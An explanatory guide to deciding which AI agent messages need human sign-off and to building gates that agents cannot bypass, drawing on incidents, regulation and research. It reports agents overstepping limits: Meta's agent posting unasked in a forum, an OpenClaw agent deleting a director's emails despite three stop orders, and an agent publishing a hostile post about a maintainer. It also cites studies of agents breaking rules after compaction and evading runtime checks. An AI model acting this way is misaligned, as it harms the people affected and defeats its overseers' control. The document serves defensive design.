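The readers were colleagues, so this was not strictly an outbound statement, but the same fault in a customer forum would have put the wrong advice in front of the public under Meta's name. The agent's job required permission to read the forum but not permission to post there. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s rogue AI agent triggered a two-hour security breach* (2026), the engineer afterwards called for agents to request explicit permission before acting on a user's behalf. Clayton compared the tool to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. According to The Verge, an OpenClaw agent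 had deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox a month earlier.

### People who passed on text they had not checked

In other cases, a person stood between the AI and the public. These people used AI to help them research or write, and no agent published anything by itself. Their position was still much like an approver's, because they had the finished text in front of them and were responsible for what happened to it.

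On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, although the authors were real. In 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, freelance writer Marco Buscaglia admitted that he had used AI and missed the errors. He had written the list for King Features, a Hearst company that licenses content to newspapers. The supplement also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

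The Sun-Times circulation department chose the supplement, according to a statement by the chief executive, Melissa Bell, quoted on the writers' forum Litopia. Readers were therefore relying on that department, which relied on a syndicate, which relied on a freelancer. Buscaglia similarly told NPR that the newspaper trusted the content it bought to be accurate (*How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, 2025). Anyone along the way could have found the problem by searching a library catalog for a few of the titles.

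Readers had no way to know about this arrangement. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reports that the cover carried the Sun-Times name but did not mention a supplier. Bell called that as unacceptable as the errors, and the newspaper did not charge subscribers for the edition, as Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* reports. King Features fired Buscaglia.

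Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned a report from the consulting firm Deloitte under a contract worth about A$440,000 and published it in 2025. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, list among the report's errors three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A researcher outside the firm noticed the errors in the 237-page document.

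The first version was dated 4 July. The department put a corrected version on its website on 3 October, so the false references had stood for about three months. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an Azure OpenAI system and said the corrections did not affect the findings. The findings may well be sound, but readers of a government review depend on its references to judge that. The firm refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value, according to CFO Dive. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, also contained invented research.

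Ars Technica, a technology news site, had a written policy against publishing AI-generated material, except as a labeled demonstration. It broke that policy on 13 February 2026 with an article about Scott Shambaugh, a programmer whom an AI agent had attacked in a blog post. The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, explained on Bluesky that he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for a quotation. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site withdrew the article the same day and that its editor-in-chief later apologized to Shambaugh and to readers.

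Edwards says he didn't realize he was breaking the policy, so it could not have stopped him. Having a second author didn't prevent the mistake either. Searching Shambaugh's public blog for one of the quotations would have taken a minute.

Careful reading alone would probably not have caught any of these errors. An invented book by a real novelist sounds real, and a made-up quotation from a judge can fit the surrounding argument. To catch them, somebody has to look for the book, paper or quotation outside the draft. An approver who only reads the draft will let plausible inventions through.

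### Statements with no clear speaker

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he closed a code contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun because an AI agent had submitted it. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and the agent linked to it under the rejected contribution.

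At first nobody knew who ran the agent, so Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. This happened mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's post instead of reading his account or the full discussion.

The operator came forward later that month, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Its instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down. Their one "real rule", "Don't be an asshole", did not prevent the post.

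The agent had been reporting to a person, its operator. In a statement quoted in Shambaugh's later post (2026), the operator recalls that when the agent told him about comments on its work, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says he did not order the attack or read it before publication. He left the agent running for six days afterwards and has not explained why.

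Not everyone accepts that the agent acted alone. Willison (2026) thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce unprompted, but noted that an operator could easily prompt such an agent while staying in full control. 404 Media saw no way to tell from the information available at the time. Shambaugh believes the operator but considers the question secondary, because this kind of harassment is now easy either way.

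If the operator is telling the truth, a requirement to read each post before publication might have stopped this one, but if he wanted the attack, he would have approved it. An organization that lets employees run agents under its name faces both possibilities, and letting the person who directs an agent also approve its posts protects the organization only against attacks that person didn't intend.

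Some people blamed the wrong organization for what agents in AI Village did, even though they knew or could have found out who ran them. AI Village is a project of the nonprofit Sage, which gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. On 25 December 2025 the goal was "Do random acts of kindness". Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an unsolicited email, sent under the name of the model Claude Opus 4.5, thanking him for his work. He responded with a furious public post.

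Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness*, reconstructed the sequence from the project's public logs:

1. The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a code change.
2. It filled in the address, the subject and the text over several short sessions, and noted after each that it had not yet sent the email.
3. It clicked "send" and confirmed that the number of messages in the sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

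The log entries span about six minutes. The agent checked thoroughly that the email had gone out, but no person had decided whether Pike should receive it.

The signature named AI Village, and a notice in the email disclosed that the sender was an AI system. Some readers were still angry at Anthropic, which makes Claude but had not run the experiment. Willison considers it a mistake to put a model's name on such emails. An accurate signature does little good if the sender's name points to another company.

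Sage had already had a warning before Pike complained. Over two weeks, its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, and most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which limited the damage. After Pike's complaint, the team told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that the team should probably have done so sooner.

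Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor substitute for taking away the email accounts. He then realized that Sage would need an instruction anyway, because an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. He also thinks the project worried about the wrong thing. He takes it as obvious that agents will make mistakes, and he objects that they could write to strangers without anyone reviewing the messages first.

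In May 2026, Willison (2026) made the same complaint about a different experiment. Its agent had sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel orders it had got wrong. The agent had also submitted material to the police, who sent it back for revision. The suppliers and police had to do work because of the agent's mistakes, whereas Pike had only received an unwanted email.

### What the incidents have in common and what they leave out

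| What failed | Incidents | Who could have stopped the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Replies went to customers without a checkpoint | Cursor, Who Gives A Crap, Revolut, Facebook | A support employee with the current policy, price or ticket record |
| An agent posted an answer meant for one person | Meta | The engineer who had asked for the answer |
| The people responsible did not check | Sun-Times, Deloitte, Ars Technica | Anyone who looked up the books, references or quotations |
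| The speaker was unclear | Matplotlib, AI Village | The operator, if willing to read messages before release |

The last column is partly guesswork, because companies rarely publish a full account of what went wrong.

The table also cannot show which failure is most common, since it includes only incidents that became public, often because the person affected had an audience. Bennett has more than 100,000 subscribers on YouTube, Cursor's customers post on Hacker News, and Shambaugh and Pike are well known among programmers. The press does not hear about a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund, believes it and gives up.

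Strange failures also attract more attention than costly ones. Early in 2026, Olive, the chatbot of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, became known for rambling about its mother. It had also quoted wrong prices (University of Sydney, 2026), which matter more to shoppers.

Incident databases have the same gap when they draw on the news. The OECD's monitor collects its cases automatically from news sources, according to the AI Incident Database. AI also writes some of the monitor's descriptions. The one in *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* mistakenly refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", when Meta had only compared its own tool to OpenClaw.

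The reports also don't give the number of messages each agent sent. Without that number, readers can't tell whether an agent stated a false policy once in a hundred support emails, which would be alarming, or once in ten million, which might be better than a human team manages. The reports leave out organizations whose checkpoints worked, because reporters have no story when an approver deletes a bad draft.

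None of the incidents clearly involves an approver who read an agent's queued draft and wrongly approved it. Such mistakes may be rare. They may also look like ordinary employee errors to outsiders, because a person approved the message and nobody had reason to mention the agent.

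## Deciding which statements and actions need a person's sign-off

An employee who knew Cursor's login policy could have stopped the reply that invented a different one, but only by reading through a queue of replies that were probably mostly fine. An organization has to decide which statements are worth reviewing this way. One workable procedure is to list every channel the agent can speak through, score each kind of statement, assign each kind to a tier, and write a rule precise enough for software to apply most of it.

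### Listing the channels

The list should start from the agent's accounts and permissions, because a job description leaves things out, such as the Meta agent's permission to post in the forum. Email, chat and social media accounts are easy to remember, but people are more likely to forget calendar invitations, comments in documents shared with clients, ticket notes customers can read, contact forms on other companies' websites, replies in public code repositories and anything else the agent can reach through a browser.

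For each channel, the organization records whose name the recipient sees, how many people can read the message and whether software can hold it before it is sent. If software can't hold messages, as in many live chats, the agent should not make statements there that need approval. The furniture shop's agent can tell a customer in the chat that a colleague will confirm the refund by email, and the email can wait for an approver.

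Some channels will turn out to be unnecessary, and closing them is cheaper than paying people to approve what goes through them. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and blocking the rest with access controls instead of instructions in the prompt.

### Scoring each kind of statement

The next step is to sort statements by content, such as refund notices and price offers, rather than by channel, such as email. Singapore's framework offers a starting set of risk factors. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), announced the first version in January. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

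IMDA separates factors that make a failure more harmful from factors that make it more likely. Several factors describe the agent as a whole: how freely it plans its own steps, how complex the system is, whether an outside company runs it, and whether it reads untrusted material from the web. These are usually the same for every message the agent sends, so the organization can score them once. Other factors vary with the kind of statement. IMDA wrote its list for deciding where to use agents at all, so outbound statements need four more factors, which are in the last four rows of this table.

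| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | A delivery estimate | A safety instruction |
| Sensitive data | Opening hours | Details of a customer's account |
| Reversibility | A proposed appointment | A signed contract |
| Task complexity | Copying a tracking status | Applying a policy with several exceptions |
| Audience size | One customer | Every subscriber, or the press |
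| Legal weight | General information | A price, a waiver or an admission |
| Novelty | A question the agent has answered thousands of times | A question about last week's policy change |
| Named person or company | Nobody outside the conversation | A competitor accused of fraud |

Whether a statement is new depends on the facts as well as the wording. Revolut's answer about a termination fee would have been routine until the company waived the fee for some customers. Statements that name an outsider deserve their own row because the person harmed may not be a customer, as with the publishers who took Google to court in Munich but had not asked it anything.

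Reversibility is harder to apply. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails outside parties. IMDA classifies sent communications as irreversible. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every email, which would be impractical at scale.

A useful test for outbound statements is whether a correction would repair the harm. If a shop's agent gives a customer the wrong delivery day, a second email usually fixes the problem, provided it arrives before the customer takes the day off work. A second email does much less good after the agent has accused a supplier of fraud or sent one customer's address to another.

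A scale of low, medium and high is enough for each factor. The highest score among the factors that affect harm should set the starting tier. Novelty and complexity, which make errors more likely, can then move a statement to a stricter tier. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because an admission of fault to a single customer may score high only for legal weight, and an average could rank it below a harmless newsletter.

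### Three tiers from an IT help desk

IMDA's framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos built an agent to handle its own employees' IT requests. Before launching it, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to set three tiers, which the furniture shop can adapt to its outbound statements.

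| Tier | Dayos's IT requests | The shop's statements | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% of requests, such as password resets and status inquiries | Order status, refund within policy | The agent acts alone, and a person checks a sample afterwards |
| 2 | 30%, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems | Exception to policy, price offer, press statement | The agent prepares the action and a person approves it |
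| 3 | 10%, such as security changes | Legal admission | A person does the work without the agent |

In Dayos's first tier, the agent proposes a solution, and the employee who made the request confirms it or objects. No engineer is involved, but every two weeks a reviewer audits a cross-section of cases, using the agent's recorded reasoning and a confidence score. In the second tier, the agent checks logs, identifies the probable cause and writes up a fix, which runs only after a qualified engineer signs off. Dayos may open parts of the third tier to the agent once safeguards improve. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in license fees, but the case study includes no error rates. The case study is therefore evidence that sorting work into tiers this way is practical, but not that the boundaries between the tiers are in the right place.

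Dayos's tiers don't transfer perfectly to the shop. Dayos automates its first tier because someone can reverse every action in it. The shop can't take back a sent email, even if it adds the after-the-fact review that the CMA expects for refund agents. Customers also usually can't tell when an answer about the returns policy is wrong, whereas an employee who asks for a password reset can tell whether it worked. The shop should therefore reserve its first tier for statements that it can check against its own records and whose errors it can tolerate.

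A refund within policy doesn't need sign-off, even though it is a commitment, because the customer is already entitled to the money and the amount is in the order record. An exception to policy has no such record, so somebody with authority has to decide whether to make it. The same distinction applies to price offers. Quoting the list price is close to reporting an order status, but negotiating, as BMW Toronto's Quinn did, requires an approver who is authorized to set prices.

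The head of communications can approve a press statement the agent has drafted, though a company in a crisis may prefer to write its own. An admission such as "our courier caused the damage" can affect a lawsuit or an insurance claim, so a lawyer should decide whether the company should say anything at all before the agent drafts a statement. A reviewer who starts with a finished draft and an "approve" button skips that decision.

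The 60/30/10 split describes one company's IT requests and is not a target. A shop that mostly sends tracking updates might put 95% of its messages in the first tier, while a law firm might put almost none there.

### Writing the rule

The names of the tiers' contents are not precise enough to serve as a rule. Dayos puts "access requests" in its first tier and "permission modifications" in its third, and both phrases could describe giving an employee access to a folder. Dayos presumably has a more detailed definition. The shop needs one too, for example:

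- The agent may send a refund notice without approval if the order is less than 30 days old, the item is on the returns list, and the amount matches the order record and is no more than $300.
- A support manager must approve any other refund.
- If a message mentions an injury, a lawsuit or a journalist, the agent sends nothing and passes the conversation to a named manager.
- Any kind of statement that the rule does not list waits for approval.

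Software can check the date, the item and the amount, but a rule that the agent must ask for approval in "sensitive" cases leaves the agent to judge what is sensitive. An agent that misjudges a case will also skip the checkpoint. IMDA recommends denying new actions by default when no approval policy covers them, which is similar to the last point in the list.

One message can contain several kinds of statement, and the riskiest should determine its tier. "Your replacement table arrives on Tuesday" is an order status update. If the agent adds "and we are sorry that our driver injured your dog", the message also contains an admission.

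Before adopting a rule, the organization can test it against known failures. Cursor's reply about being logged out answered an ordinary account question, so a rule based on the topic of the customer's message would have let it through. To stop that reply, the rule would have to hold for sign-off any policy statement that does not match a policy on file. Who Gives A Crap's agent would have needed a similar condition for prices.

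### When a review is worth its cost

Many statements will fall between two tiers, and an estimate of costs can help to place them. Reviewing a statement before release pays for itself if

**chance of an error × loss from the error × catch rate > cost of the review**

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. The catch rate is there because a review that misses the error prevents nothing. These illustrative figures compare a refund notice with a press statement:

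| | Refund notice | Press statement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1% | 2% |
| Loss from the error | $200 | $250,000 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Average loss prevented | $1.20 | $3,000 |
| Cost of the review | $2 | $150 |

The shop should send the refund notice without approval and have someone review the press statement. Neither decision depends much on the catch rate. Even an approver who caught every error would only break even on refund notices, because 1% of $200 is $2, the cost of a review. Reviewing the press statement would be worthwhile at any catch rate above 3%.

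The formula can also set the limit in a written rule. If a mistaken notice costs the shop the whole refund and the other figures stay the same, review is worth its cost for refunds of about $333 or more, slightly above the $300 limit in the shop's rule.

At $40 an hour, three minutes of an approver's time costs $2. Review also makes customers wait, and approvers sometimes reject correct statements. If the delay makes one customer in 500 cancel an order worth $100 in profit, it adds 20 cents to the cost of each review.

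### Where the estimate misleads

An estimate based on average losses can miss rare, severe errors. Suppose that one refund notice in 100,000 includes another customer's bank details and costs the shop $500,000. This adds $5 to the average loss per notice. At a catch rate of 60%, the value of each review rises by $3, from $1.20 to $4.20, which is more than its $2 cost. But a shop that has sent 50,000 notices has about a 60% chance of never having seen such an error, so it may well leave the error out of its estimate. The average also doesn't reflect that a small shop might not survive the loss. In this case, keeping bank details away from the agent is better than paying someone to read every notice.

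The error rate is often unknown, especially for a new agent. If a careful check of 100 refund notices finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, according to a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of items checked. At that rate, each review would prevent $3.60 in losses on average, so reviewing would be worth its cost. The shop would need to check about 180 notices without finding an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1.67%, the point at which review breaks even. Few organizations issue enough press statements to estimate their error rate this way.

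Estimates of the loss are no more reliable. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call methods for pricing agent failures "still nascent". The shop can try a low and a high figure. If both lead to the same decision, it doesn't need a better estimate.

The formula also treats every message separately, but an agent's errors often occur together. Suppose the shop sends 2,000 refund notices a day with an average error rate of 1%. That could mean 20 scattered errors every day, costing $4,000, or 99 days without an error followed by one day, after a change in the returns policy, when all 2,000 notices are wrong and the shop loses $400,000. An approver who holds and checks the first 20 notices each morning, at a cost of $40, would almost certainly notice the second pattern, so reading every notice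 to guard against it is wasteful. The check works only if the approver has the new policy, because an approver with the same outdated document as the agent will approve all 20.

### How FINRA treats brokerage firms' communications

Some organizations can't decide this entirely for themselves, because a regulator already requires a person to approve certain statements. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, has had such a rule since long before firms used AI agents. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a "retail communication" as a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal, an appropriately qualified supervisor, must approve the message before the firm uses it. The firm must keep a copy and record who approved it and when.

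Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors count as correspondence, which firms must supervise but need not approve one by one. The same applies to retail communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services, and to posts in an "online interactive electronic forum". A principal must approve a fixed web page that promotes a fund, but not necessarily a reply in a live discussion of that fund. The ban on false, exaggerated or misleading claims covers all these communications.

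The exception for interactive posts is practical, since a conversation can't easily wait for a supervisor, but it doesn't mean that such posts are safe. FINRA concedes in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) that the line between static and interactive content has blurred. It considers other factors more relevant to the risk, such as whether a paid influencer has any qualifications. An organization that exempts its chat agent from approval because customers won't wait should also limit what the agent may say.

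FINRA's notice, dated 9 July 2026, proposes to drop the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication before use. Firms would write their own procedures for deciding which communications need approval. Firms that did not require approval for every communication would have to train staff, monitor what goes out and keep evidence that the procedures work. FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated communications as one reason for the change. It says firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generates them.

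The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider. Several match the scoring table, including the complexity of the product, the method of distribution and whether the message recommends or promotes something. The table lacks another factor, the history of problems with a particular product, service or method. The shop could use that history to move a kind of statement to a stricter tier after a serious error.

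The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. The proposal does not change firms' duties by itself, and Rule 2210 as posted on FINRA's website still requires a principal's approval.

FINRA also published figures on how often approved communications break its rules. Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before filing. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff found that 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use were noncompliant, as were 24% of the 4,501 filed before first use. Many faults therefore remained after a qualified person had approved the communications. The figures do not measure what share of faulty drafts the principals caught, because nobody counted the drafts they rejected.

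The higher noncompliance rate for communications filed before use comes mostly from new firms, which must file in advance during their first year. FINRA found 889 of their 1,295 filings noncompliant, or 69%. Without new firms, the rate for advance filings would be roughly 6%.

### The EU's exception for reviewed text

Under EU law, human review is optional, but it can exempt an organization from having to disclose its use of AI. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires this disclosure when an organization publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The exemption applies if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers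 of AI systems* (2026) confirm.

This duty does not cover most of the furniture shop's messages. The European Commission does not count private correspondence as published text, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. The duty also does not cover advertisements and product descriptions, unless they make claims about topics such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. It would probably cover an article on the shop's website about fire safety in sofas, or a listed company's report to investors.

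The labeling exception applies only if a reviewer with relevant knowledge carries out a "deliberate examination of the substance", which includes at least checking the facts. The Commission says that spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy don't qualify. An organization can publish a sustainability report without a label if compliance staff have properly reviewed it, but it must label an article that a second AI system has edited and a person has checked only for grammar.

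The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off, so the approver has to see the final version. An agent that shortens an approved article for social media may have created a text that needs another review. The exception also requires the organization to make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, for instance in its website's legal information.

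The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. The Commission approved the draft text in July and planned to adopt the guidelines formally once all language versions were ready. Its website now describes them as adopted. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI output in machine-readable form, but that extension does not cover Article 50(4).

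One way to demonstrate compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories commit to policies for human review or editorial control before publication. An organization without the staff for this can instead label the text and publish it.

### Approving everything or approving little

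The best argument for having a person approve everything is that sorting messages by risk can go wrong. Cursor's invented policy appeared in a reply to an ordinary question, and even a refund notice can occasionally contain a disastrous error. If a person reads every message, nobody has to predict which ones are dangerous. This is also simple at low volumes. If a business's agent writes 30 emails a day, someone can read them all in half an hour at a minute each, and maintaining risk tiers may take longer. FINRA's proposal would let firms keep universal approval if they find it cheaper or more suitable than a risk-based system.

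When reviewers already handle many approvals, adding more lowers the share of errors they catch. Suppose one employee at a shop approves 50 price offers a day, each with a 2% chance of a $5,000 error. If the employee catches 60% of the errors, the reviews prevent an average of $3,000 in losses a day. The shop then adds 500 refund notices to the queue, and the catch rate drops to 40%. Reviewing the refund notices prevents $400 in losses a day, but the price-offer reviews now prevent only $2,000. The shop is $600 a day worse off, not counting the cost of the extra reviews.

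The European Commission's standard for human review strengthens the case for requiring few approvals. An approver who has to check the facts of each text can't process hundreds a day, and an organization that sends them hundreds anyway will get the cursory approval that the Commission rejects. FINRA has also removed some approval requirements for how brokers allocate bulk orders among accounts. Its *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) refers to the "limited utility" of a principal's approval in an automated environment. This is weaker evidence for statements to the public, where a wrong sentence can mislead someone even if every number is correct.

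A busy organization has a stronger case for requiring few approvals, provided it has evidence about the messages it sends without them. A new agent has no record, and FINRA's figures on new firms are a reason for caution about relying on inexperienced communicators, although those communicators were people. The shop can begin by holding everything the agent writes for approval, at a volume its staff can check properly. It can move refund notices to the first tier once someone has compared about 180 of them with the order records and found no errors. When the returns policy changes, that record is no longer good evidence about the next notice, so refund notices should go back to an approver until the agent has built up a new record.

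## Building the gate so that nothing goes out unapproved

The quickest way to set up a checkpoint is to add a line such as "ask before sending" to the agent's instructions, but this leaves the agent to decide whether to ask. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, lost part of her inbox after an agent stopped asking for approval.

### Why "ask before sending" is not a gate

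Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which Willison reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails. She ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026).

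Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the agent's software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect in seven models. Each test gave the agent a rule, filled the conversation with harmless work and then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule that was still in view. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, and for a ban on emailing people outside the company the rate rose by 62 percentage points. Telling the model to keep safety rules in its summaries is not enough. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), 53% of the rules survived one round of summarizing with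 that instruction, and 10% survived five.

The rules didn't decay when Chen put them in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software doesn't summarize, whereas Yue had typed hers into the chat. But an agent can also break a rule it still has. When *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gave an agent a written policy, the agent carried out forbidden calls in 13–15% of "threat episodes", compared with over 98% without the policy. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of AI models responding to security incidents, the same policy text made one model break approval rules less often and another much more often.

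Prompt instructions prevent many bad drafts, but *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) aptly calls them "Pretty Please" requests. A gate has to be a system-level control, meaning a limit that software outside the agent enforces. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide to using OpenClaw, recommends such controls for high-stakes and irreversible actions because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done little harm.

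### An agent that can only write drafts

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents separated approving a change from the ability to make it. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a program usually also held the login that put it into effect. Now the agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead without the review. The paper proposes giving the login to a separate service that acts only on a valid approval.

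For the furniture shop's emails, the design works like this:

1. The agent can create drafts, but it has no password or access token for any account that can send or publish.
2. When the agent submits a draft, software freezes it and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the draft changes.
3. The shop's written rule determines whether the draft needs a person's approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises using fixed rules here instead of a language model, because hostile text in a customer's message could lead a model to rate the draft as low-risk.
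4. The approver approves, edits or rejects the draft through a login that the agent cannot use.
5. A release service, which alone holds the sending credentials, checks the approval and sends the draft.
6. If nobody decides in time, the draft expires unsent.

The approval record for a refund above the shop's $300 limit might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Draft | 48213, version 2 |
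| Channel and sender | Email, from the support account |
| Recipient | The customer on order 7731, no copies |
| Content | Fingerprint of the text and one attached PDF |
| Decision | Approved after an edit: refund changed from $420 to $380 |
| Approver | Maria Keller, support manager |
| Decided and expires | 10:42 and 14:42 the same day |
| Rule in force | Refund rule, version 6 |
| Used | 10:43 |

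Before sending a draft that needs approval, the release service runs a check such as this one:

```
release(draft):
    approval = find_approval(draft.id)

    hold the draft if any of these is true:
        there is no approval, or the decision was "reject"
        the approval has expired or has already been used
        the fingerprint of the text, recipients, channel and
            attachments differs from the one in the approval
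        the approver has no authority over this kind of statement
        the order record has changed since the approval

    mark the approval as used
    send the draft with the release service's credentials
    log the result
```

The fingerprint has to cover the recipient, the channel and any attachments as well as the text. A refund offer approved for one customer discloses personal data if it goes to another, and a frank email becomes a public statement if the agent posts it. The software should fingerprint the contents of attachments, because a file can change while its name stays the same. Fingerprinting a link doesn't detect changes to the page behind it after approval, so the shop can attach a copy of the page instead.

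Any edit made after approval, however small, voids the approval. Changing one letter can turn "we can not refund you" into "we can now refund you", and software that let minor edits through would have to judge which edits are minor. If the approver makes the edit, the approval covers the edited version. If the agent rewrites the draft in response to a comment, the new version needs a new approval.

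An approval can become outdated even if the draft hasn't changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment that someone approves shortly before the company blocks the supplier. At the shop, a colleague might refund the customer by phone while the approved email is still waiting, so the release service checks the order record again and approvals expire. A price offer may need a limit of an hour or two, while an answer about fabric care can wait for days.

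Each approval works only once, to keep a technical fault from sending the same offer twice. The difficult case is when the mail server accepts the message but fails to confirm it. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the service retry with a code that lets the receiving system recognize a duplicate. If the mail system doesn't support such codes, someone at the shop should check the sent folder before anyone tries again.

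Treating silence as refusal is safe but can leave customers without an answer. AWS recommends passing an unanswered approval request to a second reviewer or a manager, and normally blocking the action if they don't respond either. IMDA also recommends denying actions by default when approvers are unreachable.

The log should record who decided, when the request reached them and when they answered, but it cannot replace the check before sending. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved. They concede that even a valid record does not show that the reviewer decided correctly. They tested their design on reconstructed records of past decisions and have not yet compared it with an approval system in use.

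### Confirming a draft or taking it back for editing

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents, offers two levels of human approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates them with an assistant that books employees' time off.

The simpler level is user confirmation. The employee sees a request for three days off and clicks "Confirm" or "Reject". The developer chooses which actions need confirmation, and an action doesn't run if the user denies it, according to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. The other level is return of control. The agent hands the prepared request back to the application, which displays it as a form. The employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form. The application then books the leave itself.

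Return of control usually suits outbound statements better than simple confirmation. Many drafts are nearly right, and an approver who can only say yes or no must either reject a good email over one wrong date or let the error through. Like the release service, return of control also prevents the agent from taking the final action itself. Simple confirmation is enough when there is little to edit, as in a standard notice with an amount from the order record.

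An edit option takes more work to build and introduces new errors. In the time-off example, the agent checks a three-day request against the employee's balance of five days. If the employee then changes the request to 100 days, only a check in the application itself can stop it. The shop should also recheck its refund limits after an approver edits the amount, in case someone types $3,800 instead of $380.

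Both levels assume that the person using the application is also the right person to approve the action. That is true of an employee's own time off, but not of a customer asking a shop's agent for a refund, who would readily confirm it. When someone else needs to review the action, AWS suggests a workflow that pauses until an approval application returns the reviewer's decision.

### How statements get around the gate

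A gate on email doesn't cover other channels, such as the forum where Meta's agent posted its unapproved answer. Some channels are hard to see. Zhang and colleagues describe an approved change to an invoice that also triggers an automatic notification nobody approved. The furniture shop would have this problem if its order system emailed customers whenever an order's status changed to "refunded".

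Checking each tool call will not find every such route, because an agent that can run programs may produce the same effect indirectly. In tests with coding agents, *ActPlane* (2026) found that three kinds of runtime checks, including checks on tool calls, detected 34–40% of rule violations. Enforcement in the operating system detected more, but still only 77.2%. Removing the agent's ability to send is safer than trying to recognize every attempt. IMDA recommends passing all of an agent's outgoing connections through an intermediary that limits which services the agent can contact, and keeping such controls where the agent cannot change them.

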